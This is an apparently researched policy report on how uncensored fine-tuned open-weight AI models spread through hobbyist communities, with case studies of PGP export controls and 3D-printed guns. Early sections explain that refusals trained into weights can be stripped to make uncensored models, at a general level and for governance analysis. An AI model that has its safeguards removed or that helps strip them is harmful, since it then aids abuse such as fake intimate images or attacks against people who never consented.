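# How dangerous capabilities of fine-tuned AI models spread through hobbyist communities, and how to forecast it

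## What it means for a model capability to spread

Diffusion, or spread, is the movement of a technology from the few people who first have it to a wider population. Artificial intelligence (AI) usually spreads as a file. The file contains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run it. Some companies keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or an app. These models are called closed. Others publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Hobbyists modify published models for pleasure, on principle or for profit, and then share the results. Most of their work is harmless, but some of it produces models that will help a user fake intimate pictures of a neighbour, break into a computer or plan an attack. Governments and companies would like to forecast the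 spread of these capabilities and perhaps slow it.

A company can quickly correct, restrict or withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall weights it has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists this among the risks of publishing weights, along with safeguards being easier to remove and use being harder to monitor. It also gives the case for publishing, which is that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a small company or a team working on a minority language can get a capable model only by building on someone else's. People often call models with published weights "open source", but the term is loose because most developers withhold the training code and data.

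### From a laboratory to a laptop

On 14 August 2025 Google released Gemma 3 270M, an open-weight model with 270 million weights. The largest open-weight models now have trillions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it could run on a phone with no internet connection. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* recommended it to developers who wanted a cheap model specialized for one task and needed to keep their users' data on the device. Two months later *Own your AI*, by three Google employees (Ballantyne, Mayes and Quan, 2025), showed how to turn it into an emoji translator.

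When asked to put a phrase into emojis, the model as released tends to add a cheerful sentence. Fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on a small set of chosen examples, here phrases paired with the right emojis, until it answers only with emojis. The training takes minutes on a graphics processor that Google lets people use for free.

Fine-tuning is that cheap because it changes very little of the model. One layer might contain a table of weights W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, so that the model computes with W + BA. Training then has to set only 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original table. A hobbyist can save these numbers as a separate file, called an adapter, and share it without the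 model. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists an adapter of about 6 megabytes for a small model whose full weights take up about 700. The adapter only works with the base model, but anyone who already has that model needs to download only the adapter.

The next step is compression, which stores each of the model's weights less precisely. Ballantyne and his co-authors cut their emoji model from over a gigabyte to under 300 megabytes by using 4 bits per weight instead of 16. With larger models, this step determines who can take part. Gemma 4 12B, which has about 12 billion weights, needs about 26.7 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, 13.4 at 8 bits and 6.7 at 4 bits, according to Google. Only the compressed copies fit on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* advertises the model for such laptops, with installation taking a couple of clicks in a desktop program.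 Compression can reduce quality somewhat, though Google also publishes versions that it trained to tolerate the rounding. These memory figures are only for running the model, and fine-tuning it takes far more.

The emoji translator runs offline in a web browser, and its maker can upload it to Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). Neither Google nor the hub can see what anyone types into a downloaded copy. Ballantyne and his co-authors wrote that people had published 85,000 variations on Google's Gemma models by October 2025.

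Training made the model chatty, and more training removed the chattiness. Guardrails are also learned behavior. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, as WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, explains for lay readers. The provider of a closed model can add filters that check inputs and outputs, but those run on the provider's machines and are not included when someone downloads a model. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so a person who has the weights can weaken or remove them, which makes an uncensored model.

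### Who the hobbyists are

For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and closely read a sample of the busiest threads. They found concrete motives among forum users, but their data end in January 2025, and people who post on a forum are not a representative sample of people who download model files.

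Many members like to tinker, and a machine they already own lets them do so without paying for each use. One estimated that processing 8 billion tokens (word fragments) would cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another calculated that an expensive computer would take six years of constant use to pay for itself, so saving money is not always the real reason. Members also often mention privacy. One used a model in therapy work and could not send patients' words to a company. Others had seen an online model change without notice and break what they had built on it. Horror writers and people who play out erotic stories with a chatbot want a model that won't interrupt them with objections; one critic compared an over-cautious model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Some members sell custom models to businesses.

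Academic researchers have practical reasons to use local models. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an automatic interviewer built on them because interviews are confidential, European data-protection law makes it awkward to send them to a commercial provider, and a study is hard to repeat if it relies on a model its owner may alter or retire. None of these reasons requires a model without guardrails, but security work sometimes does. WYSU quotes people who mention research on cyber defence and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The developer of a guardrail-removal tool gave NPR a political reason, saying that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable and that unrestricted models available only to the powerful would entrench their power.

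None of these people needs bad intentions to help someone who has them, because each passes work on to others. The person who alters a model may never have been in contact with those who shrink it or misuse it. Lee and colleagues describe a member who published a fine-tuned model but could not afford to make it in other sizes; strangers donated the computing power, trained three more and posted compressed copies. Such chains are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history, found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two modifications away from an original. Some groups now mostly repackage other people's models, and three of them accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a research company's survey, found the same division of labour among uncensored models. It also found a commercial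 service that had commissioned a model from a producer with hobbyist origins, which volunteers then repackaged and shared like any other.

### Five stages, and what each count misses

"It has spread" can mean several things, and much confusion in this field comes from evidence for one of them standing in for another. Five stages keep them apart:

1. The file is available: someone has put it where a stranger can download it.
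2. It is easy to use: a person with ordinary equipment and no special training can run it.
3. Many people have it.
4. Some of them use it for harm.
5. The harm is measurable, in arrests, hotline reports, losses or injuries that somebody counts.

A technology can stop spreading at any of these points. The cause is often a bottleneck, something scarce that people still need to make the downloaded file useful, such as hardware, materials, skill or a host.

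Availability is the easiest stage to count. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. A repository is a folder, and the same model may be in a dozen of them in different formats, so 10a Labs warns that its own totals count repositories, not distinct models. Totals depend just as much on how a study defines an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, including early ones that never had guardrails. 10a Labs included only models whose makers had deliberately removed the guardrails, counted compressed copies separately, and found less than a third as many.

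A published model may also have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that only 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models had at least 200 downloads, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Ease of use may explain part of the difference in downloads. 10a Labs distinguishes "published" models from "deployable" ones, and found that new applications multiplied when simple installers matured, some months before the biggest jump in uploads. The timing doesn't prove that easier installation caused the growth, but it is consistent with complaints on r/LocalLLaMA, where members called installation a nightmare.

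Hugging Face's public download figures count requests for files rather than people. Under the rule in its *Models Download Stats*, every request to certain files in a repository counts, even one that only asks about a file and transfers none of it. Someone who copies a whole folder of compressed versions is counted several times. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the public figures also don't filter out repeat downloads by the same user. Much of the traffic is automated. For example, one popular program for running models fetches the same old, small model whenever its developers run their automatic tests. To correct for this, *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses internal data that allow one download per user, per model, per day, and ignores downloads of any model more than a year old.

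Download counts can also understate use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers, and that other sites distribute the same files. The report excludes repackaged copies from its count of fine-tuned models because they would inflate it. This is sensible for measuring new work but wrong for measuring how many people can run a model at home. Download figures are not a reliable count of users, but the report's figures are still useful for tracking trends, and Lambert and Brand report that other measures of use move the same way.

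There is almost no data on whether people who have a model go on to misuse it, because the model runs on private computers and a novelist's download looks the same as a fraudster's.

Evidence of harm appears late, if it appears at all. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls arrests and prosecutions a "lagging indicator". They reflect conduct from months or years before, and only the cases that reached a charge. A year with few prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that a new model is harmless. Even a charge that mentions a model does not establish the model's uplift, which is the difference between what a person could do with its help and what the same person could have done with a search engine and other available sources.

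Harm counts can also greatly overstate the harm. NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been scanning the data it uses to train its models. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material; the scans had matched known images of real victims. Reports of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse images came to a little over 7,000. That count doesn't measure the problem either, because companies can't report images that someone makes offline on a home computer.

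### What "slowed" can mean

A control may slow a technology by delaying when a capability reaches a given stage. For a dangerous AI capability, the natural measure is the lag between its first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in a model that anyone can download. A control may instead leave the date unchanged but reduce the number of users by making the file inconvenient to find or run. It may lower quality, so that the version in circulation is worse than the one the first holders have. Or it may move the activity somewhere less visible.

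The last of these can easily look like a fall in users. When a hub deletes a model, downloads there drop to zero the same day, whether people gave up or went elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that removal will deter many casual users, while determined ones will find a copy that somebody stored or reposted. Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted to one another that removals would push people towards black markets and files from untrusted sources. They have an interest in saying so, but download counts from the hub alone could not disprove it.

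### The kinds of lever

A governance lever is any rule or action by a state, company or community meant to slow or limit the spread or use of a technology. The main kinds are these:

- Export and publication controls forbid people to send certain technical information abroad or to post it online.
- Criminal and civil laws penalise a harmful use, the possession of certain material or the supply of a tool for making it.
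- Hosts, such as model hubs, code-sharing sites and forums, delete files and close accounts.
- Payment companies, advertisers and app stores cut off a service's money or its customers.
- Developers keep the weights closed, or test a model first and release it in stages to larger and larger groups.
- Licences and sign-up gates make people accept conditions, or identify themselves, before they download.
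- Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train a model to resist later tampering.
- Controls on a bottleneck restrict something the file needs in order to do damage, as when companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for.
- Communities set norms of their own and expel members who break them.
- Resilience measures leave the file alone and prepare its likely targets, for example with plans for responding to a cyberattack.

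## Strong cryptography: PGP and the US export controls

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email by scrambling a message so that only the intended reader can restore it. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet, although US law then treated strong encryption as a munition and made it a crime to export it without a licence. The dispute that followed lasted until January 2000, when the government gave up most of the controls. The controls did not keep strong encryption from programmers or from anyone who went looking for a program like PGP. They restricted much more effectively the far larger number of people who used whatever encryption came with their web browser, although people still cite the dispute as proof that no state can restrict software.

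### How a program became a munition

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, trace the controls to the early Cold War, when governments and armed forces were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment. The State Department put all of it on the munitions list, whatever its purpose. Other goods with both civilian and military uses came under the Commerce Department, which considered whether a foreign buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions law had no such test, so officials could refuse an export even if the refusal achieved nothing. Each licence named a product and its final customer, and approval could take weeks or months. This process did not suit companies that sold software through chains of resellers.

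In the 1970s researchers outside the military began publishing serious work on encryption. The most important result was public-key cryptography, which PGP uses. Each person has a pair of linked keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the private key opens it, so two strangers can write to each other securely without first agreeing on a secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on such research, but an academic committee recommended only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment. According to Diffie and Landau, the government soon saw that it could not control research but could still control products, and used export licences to do so.

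PGP did not fit that plan, because it was free and anyone could copy it. Its keys were far longer than the export rules permitted, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the decision had something to do with MIT Press having published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners handle easily. The government never challenged the implied claim that the Constitution protects a book even if a machine can easily read it.

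Rules issued at the end of that year kept this distinction. Anyone could export encryption code on paper, but exporting the same text on a floppy disk required a licence. However, officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version of PGP and rebuilt the program from it.

### Bernstein, Clipper and the retreat

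Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government over the export rules. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out the facts in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Bernstein had written an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to expose what he saw as an absurd distinction in the rules. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are common programs that reduce any input to a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned such a function into an encryption system in fewer than four printed pages of code. When he asked whether he could publish it, the State Department told him he needed a licence for the code, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper. It later dropped the claim about the paper.

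In May 1999 two of the three appeal judges found the licensing scheme unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas precisely to one another, much as economists draw graphs, and that the code remains protected speech even though a computer can also run it. They objected mainly to the officials' discretion. The government could refuse any export that it thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no firm deadline and no review by a judge. The majority called its holding narrow and expressed no opinion on compiled programs, the form that a computer runs directly and that most users download. The dissenting judge thought that exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who want the code want to use it, not to discuss it.

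According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. The government then changed its rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. Bernstein's limited win on appeal therefore set no binding precedent, although people often cite it as if it had.

While it defended the licences, the government also tried to promote encryption that would let it read messages. In early 1993 it proposed a standard known as Clipper to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which was then over fifteen years old. Clipper used longer keys than DES, but federal agencies would hold copies of them, split into parts, so that investigators could decrypt messages. The government adopted the standard, but hardly anyone bought products that used it. For two years from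 the start of 1997, the government let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems from which investigators could recover the keys.

President Clinton had meanwhile moved the licensing of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). But Diffie and Landau note that the State Department's licensing staff moved along with the job. Commerce also denied encryption its usual exemptions for published software and for software already available abroad. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep them out.

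Opposition to the controls was growing, even among people the government might have expected to support them. A National Research Council panel, weighted towards former officials, concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Online shopping needed secure connections. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which was no use to them if export rules had kept good security out of it. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed five committees of the House of Representatives. European governments, alarmed by reports that the US was intercepting commercial communications, were also less inclined to follow its lead. Diffie and Landau give all of these as reasons for the government's retreat, along with the spread of open-source software. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, emphasize the end of the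 Cold War and the growth of the computer industry. PGP's spread abroad was not enough by itself to end the controls, which remained in place for more than eight years afterwards.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers almost anywhere, in most cases after a technical review. People who published free source code only had to send the government a copy or a web address. Foreign governments could buy retail products freely, but most other sales to them still needed a licence, and restrictions on seven countries remained. When the European Union lifted its internal controls that summer, the US eased exports to its members and several other countries to match. After the attacks of September 2001, a senator called for new controls on encryption, but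 he found no support and gave up within weeks.

### Strong encryption was already abroad

Two surveys, seventeen years apart, counted the encryption products available from outside the United States. For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) appealed for information on technical mailing lists and searched the web and trade publications. They found 805 products from 35 foreign countries, 149 more than a survey had listed in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES, including a cipher designed in Switzerland, and the products' average quality was comparable to that of American ones. An industry coalition that opposed the controls paid for part of the work, so the interpretation should be read with some care, but the funding does little to undermine a published list of products.

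*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the US. That foreign total is lower than the earlier survey's, but it does not show that the supply had shrunk, because neither survey was presented as complete and very few products from the first list were still there for the second. The 2016 survey also found that some projects kept their code in several countries at once or could easily move. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, at least three successors continued the work from France, Germany and Tanzania.

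Schneier and colleagues believe the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. The survey's count of products cannot quite show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the restrictions, and there might even have been fewer. Hoffman and colleagues quote an official advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that broke into online banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, though it had barely existed four years earlier. The committee also said that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American encryption contained a back door. The US government's enthusiasm for recoverable keys made that easy to believe.

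The surveys establish that a buyer almost anywhere could find strong encryption without dealing with an American company. But they count products rather than users, and most people did not shop for encryption.

### Export-grade keys

A key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Each extra bit doubles the total. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. DES used 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many.

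In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. This became known as "export-grade" encryption. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month by the crudest method. Better machines soon made it trivial. Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* describes one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. It tried 92 billion keys a second and broke a DES message in 56 hours, after going through about a quarter of the possibilities. At the same speed, trying every key would take roughly this long:

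| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | over 100 billion billion years |

The government had plenty of warning that 56-bit keys were too short. A software-industry group had hired seven specialists, including Diffie, to work out what key length businesses needed. The IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reports that they recommended at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 for data that had to stay safe for twenty years. The government eased export controls on 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after the foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key. By then customers wanted 128 bits, which took no more computing power to run.

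An intelligence agency objected to encryption much stronger than 40 bits even though PGP was freely available. Diffie and Landau attribute this to the volume of traffic the agency had to sort. Equipment that intercepts messages in bulk has a fraction of a second to decide which ones to record. If only a few people encrypt, the encryption marks their messages as interesting, but if everyone does, even with weak keys, the equipment can't sort the traffic and the recordings pile up. By that reasoning, a small number of PGP users was a nuisance, while strong encryption built into every browser and email program would have been a serious loss.

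The controls worked on the companies that made those programs. A typical American computer company earned more than half its revenue abroad, so it needed a product that it could export. Making a stronger version for Americans cost extra, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the worse one. Netscape offered two versions of its browser, but many companies decided it wasn't worth the trouble. In Diffie and Landau's account, this made strong encryption less available inside the United States as well as outside. The Commerce Department and the NSA conceded in a 1996 study, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Because these agencies helped run the controls, their admission is better evidence than the same complaint from a software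 company.

Many web servers still accepted export-grade encryption in 2015, fifteen years after the US government relaxed its export rules. Engineers had written weak options into the protocols for secure web connections so that foreign browsers could connect to American servers. These options used public keys of at most 512 bits to set up a connection. (Public keys have to be longer than the keys in the table because an attacker can break them with mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every value.) In 2015, researchers published two attacks that exploited these options, FREAK and Logjam. In both, an attacker who controls part of the network between a browser and a website alters the opening messages so that the two sides settle on a 512-bit key. The attacker breaks that key and can then read or change what passes between them. FREAK relied on faulty browsers that accepted a weak key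 they had not asked for, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Software companies issued updates that year to remove the weak keys.

### Why so few people used PGP

Even where strong encryption was free and legal, few people adopted it. The first formal user study of an encrypted email program, published in 1999, helps explain why. It tested PGP 5.0, which had buttons and menus and looked as easy to use as other software of the day. All twelve participants had been to college and used email regularly, but none could explain the difference between a public and a private key.

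Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, encrypted and signed. This meant creating a pair of keys, fetching the colleagues' public keys from a server and encrypting the message with those public keys. The experimenter answered email in the colleagues' names and complained when a message was unreadable. Only four participants managed the task. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues could not open it. Three sent the itinerary unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically.

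*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, September 2015) tested a modern PGP tool that works inside ordinary webmail. Ten pairs of students were asked to exchange confidential tax details. Only one pair succeeded, after the full 45 minutes, and it was the only pair with a member who had already learned about public-key cryptography. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Both samples were small, and the participants were all new to the software and had no expert to ask, so the results don't show how many people could have learned PGP with help. But sixteen years of development had not removed the difficulty, and people made the same mistake with the keys.

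Messaging apps took over the work of managing keys. The app creates the keys when someone installs it, fetches the other person's public key from the company's server and encrypts every message automatically. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning this on for its roughly one billion users, most of whom only had to keep the app up to date. That was 25 years after the release of PGP and 16 years after the US relaxed its controls. Poor usability was only part of the reason for the delay, since widespread encryption also required smartphones and companies willing to give up access to their customers' messages. The drawback is that users now rely on the company to hand out the right keys. Still, this change in the default brought in far more users than any change in the law had. 10a Labs reported growth in new applications after simple installers for AI models matured, which looks like a smaller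 case of the same effect.

### Do export controls on software always fail?

Diffie and Landau conclude that the US used export controls against the wide deployment of encryption for fifty years, and that the policy worked for forty of them. Diffie helped to invent public-key cryptography and joined a brief in Bernstein's case, so he had no wish to exaggerate the policy's success. But for most of those forty years the policy was easy to sustain, because there was little civilian demand for encryption and few people outside governments knew how to build a good system. The 1990s are a better test, because demand was growing and people could download the software.

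In the 1990s, opponents of the export controls argued that the rules were pointless because strong encryption was available everywhere, and also that the rules were holding encryption back. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption. Both complaints were largely correct, though they seem to contradict each other, because they applied to different people. A hobbyist who wanted PGP could get it, while someone in Germany who typed a card number into an American browser usually had a 40-bit key and probably didn't know it.

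For that second group the delay was perhaps five years, from the arrival of encryption in popular browsers around 1995 to the new rules of 2000. This figure is rough because banks and some other customers got exemptions earlier, and because it's unclear how fast companies would have adopted strong keys without the controls. Diffie and Landau admit that security was expensive to build in and that domestic demand was weak. During those years the controls mainly weakened the encryption people used. They also depended on American companies dominating the market and having offices, customers and licences to lose. The volunteers who spread Zimmermann's program had none of these. A similar rule for AI could change what a large developer puts into its products, but this history gives little reason to expect that it would stop a hobbyist from uploading an altered copy of an already public model.

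A more basic limit of the comparison is that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit judges emphasised this, citing the card numbers and private messages that people send over networks where others can read them. The government objected that it would lose its view of some dangerous people, which is a real but indirect harm. A model that fakes intimate pictures of a neighbour directly harms someone who never chose to use it. Banks, software companies and eventually the armed forces wanted the encryption controls relaxed because weak keys left them exposed. Some users, such as security researchers, have good reasons to want AI models without guardrails, but no comparable group of institutions needs those models for its own protection.

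The difference also makes PGP's clumsiness less reassuring as a precedent. Encrypted email is useful only if both sender and recipient can use it, so every novice who gave up made PGP less useful to everyone else. A person who misuses an AI model needs no cooperation from the victim. Software as awkward as PGP would still keep most people away from a dangerous model, but it would not protect anyone from the few who learned to use it.

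## Printable firearms: from the Liberator to hybrid guns

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas non-profit, published the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Anyone with a 3D printer, which builds objects from digital designs by laying down thin layers of material, could make nearly all of the gun at home. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. *Printing Violence* (2025), a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, quotes Defense Distributed's founder, Cody Wilson, as saying that the technology would "break gun control". Within a week of the release, two British journalists had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train, and the press was soon discussing the risk of hijackings on planes.

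The predicted hijackings did not happen. Until 2020, there were fewer than ten known cases a year worldwide involving any kind of printed gun, and when the number rose, most cases involved designs other than the Liberator. The Liberator was available to everyone almost overnight, but it took most of a decade and much better designs before printed guns caused measurable harm.

### The files in court

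Days after the release, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down while officials decided whether posting them had broken export rules that had once also covered encryption. The group complied, but other people already had copies and kept reposting them.

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued the department for censoring their speech. The courts refused to suspend the rules during the case. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the risk to national security outweighed the plaintiffs' interest in publishing immediately, but it did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

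In June 2018 the government reversed its position and settled the case, promising to let the group publish the files and to pay some of its legal costs. The files were due back online on 1 August, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change on 31 July. In 2019 he ruled that the State Department had acted unlawfully because it had not properly explained its reversal. The next year control over most civilian guns passed to the Commerce Department, which wrote its own restriction on posting printable gun files. The states also challenged that transfer, but an appeals court ruled against them in 2021 because Congress had barred judges from reviewing such decisions.

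Federal law is again close to where it was in 2013. According to Everytown, the Commerce Department generally treats posting gun blueprints where foreigners can access them as an illegal export, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Some sites ask users to declare that they live in the United States, and people still download files from these sites thousands of times.

In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute the files, and the law is still in dispute. Edwards (2026) reported in August that the challengers had taken their case to the Supreme Court, in *New Jersey's War on 3D Printed Guns Heads to SCOTUS*, an article for a gun-rights website. In September, the Court told the state's attorney general to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court normally asks for a response before it takes a case, so the order does not mean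 it will take this one.

### Why later designs mattered more

The Liberator was a poor weapon. It fired one shot at a time and broke after a few, and even Everytown, a gun-control group, calls it "more of a theoretical threat than a practical one". Criminals also had better options. In much of the United States, they could buy a factory-made gun privately without a background check. In Europe, illegally converted blank-firing pistols were already one of the main sources of criminal guns. People had also been making guns in workshops for generations, and a plastic pistol added little to what they could already do.

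Designers solved the problem by printing less of the gun. Hybrid guns combine printed pieces with ordinary metal goods that the law does not treat as gun parts. Other designs print only one component, which the maker combines with factory-made gun parts. This approach is mainly useful in the United States, where federal law treats a single component as the firearm and requires a serial number only on that component. A person who prints it can buy the other parts without a background check, and the finished gun performs about as well as one from a shop. Many European countries control more of the components, which gives people there more reason to choose a hybrid. The best-known hybrid appeared around 2020. Its German designer wrote the instructions for readers outside the United States, and rebels in Myanmar have since used the gun against the military government.

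*The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin et al., 2024) covers 186 cases from around the world. Fully printed guns appeared in 14 of them, hybrids in 64, and guns that joined a printed component to factory parts in 87. One design accounted for 46 of the 64 hybrid cases. Most of the printers that police found were cheap home models.

The guns that spread were hybrids, which used printed parts only where those parts were hard to get any other way, whereas the fully printed gun was a political statement. AI adapters have a similar advantage, because hobbyists only have to make the adapter and can download the much larger model it modifies for free.

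### What the case counts can and cannot show

Schaufelbühl and colleagues searched news sites, police announcements, blogs and social media, mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, and added a few cases from experts they knew. They counted illegal activity involving printed guns or gun parts, and cases where people handed such guns in. Their first case was an arrest in Japan in mid-2014. The yearly total stayed in single figures until 2020, then jumped to dozens from 2021. Police seizures made up 164 of the 186 cases. Only eight cases, including accidents, involved someone firing a printed gun or a gun with printed parts.

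*3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, a 2024 study by Rueben Dass, used a separate database of 165 arrests, raids and discoveries between 2013 and March 2024. Its sources were also mostly press reports, so the two sets of cases must overlap heavily, and neither is strong evidence that the other is accurate.

A narrower dataset from 2024 covers 35 cases involving right-wing extremists from January 2017 to June 2024, drawn from court records and daily reading of newspapers in six languages. There were four cases in 2020, eight in 2021 and eleven in 2023. In 22 cases people had tried to make or buy a printed gun, and in 12 police found only the files. The numbers are small, and a low count for a recent year may grow, because a motive can take years to come out and the compiler left out several plots whose politics were unclear. For example, police in Adelaide arrested a man with a printed gun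 in 2021, but prosecutors did not describe his plan as white nationalist until his trial in 2024.

Everytown has also compiled police recoveries of printed guns in 20 US cities and reported a rise. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan cited these figures when she introduced a bill on 3D printers in February 2026 (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation Requiring Safety Features*, 2026). Everytown's political arm is a sponsor of the bill (Senate Committee on Public Safety, *AB 2047*, 2026). Police recoveries are better evidence than news reports because they include guns that no journalist wrote about. But the 20 cities do not represent the whole country, and a police force that starts recording printed guns separately will report a rise even if printed guns have not become more common.

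National figures are larger, but they don't separate printed guns from other privately made ones. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that American police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Many were built from kits of nearly finished parts, which online shops sold without serial numbers or background checks.

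### How much of the rise is better detection?

Some of the jump in recorded cases must come from changes in reporting. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that police published more reports from 2021, which brought more press attention. Their method may also have exaggerated the jump, because they began collecting cases in February 2021 and could find earlier ones only if reports were still online. Other cases may have been missed, since officers who have never seen a printed gun can mistake it for a toy. In the United States, the Justice Department's inspector general was still calling for better tracking of printed guns in December 2021. Early reports also sometimes overstated the use of printed guns. After the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, several news outlets wrote that the gunman had used partly printed weapons in the attack, and later had to correct it.

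But better detection can't easily explain why some types of gun increased more than others. Cases with fully printed guns grew only modestly after 2020, while cases with hybrids, partly printed guns and printed accessories grew much faster. If police and reporters had just become more alert, cases with fully printed guns should have risen at a similar rate, since these crude guns are probably the easiest to recognise as printed. Data from Ontario's police tracing programme, which depend less on the press, also show an increase. The programme received 5 privately made guns in 2020, 51 in 2021, 63 in 2022 and 213 in 2023. Not all of these were printed, and officers may have become more diligent about sending them in, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase. The rise looks real, although its size is unknown.

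The delay between release and harm depends on which release one counts from. The first known arrest came about a year after the Liberator. The sharp rise in cases came about eight years after the Liberator, but only about a year after a reliable hybrid arrived around 2020. The best-known killing came eleven and a half years after the Liberator, in December 2024, when a gunman shot Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in New York. Police say the gun was probably partly printed. Everytown thinks a federal crackdown on gun kits in 2022 pushed people towards printing. That may have added to later growth in the United States, but it can't explain the start of the rise, because cases had already jumped in 2021 in both Europe and North America.

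A forecaster who watched the Liberator for five years would have wrongly concluded that printable guns in general were harmless because the Liberator was. The number of downloads was a poor warning sign, and the appearance of an inexpensive, reliable design would have been a better one. Even after the rise, 186 known cases in nine years is very few, given that one trade association estimates that more than 3 million printers are in use.

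### Strict and loose gun laws

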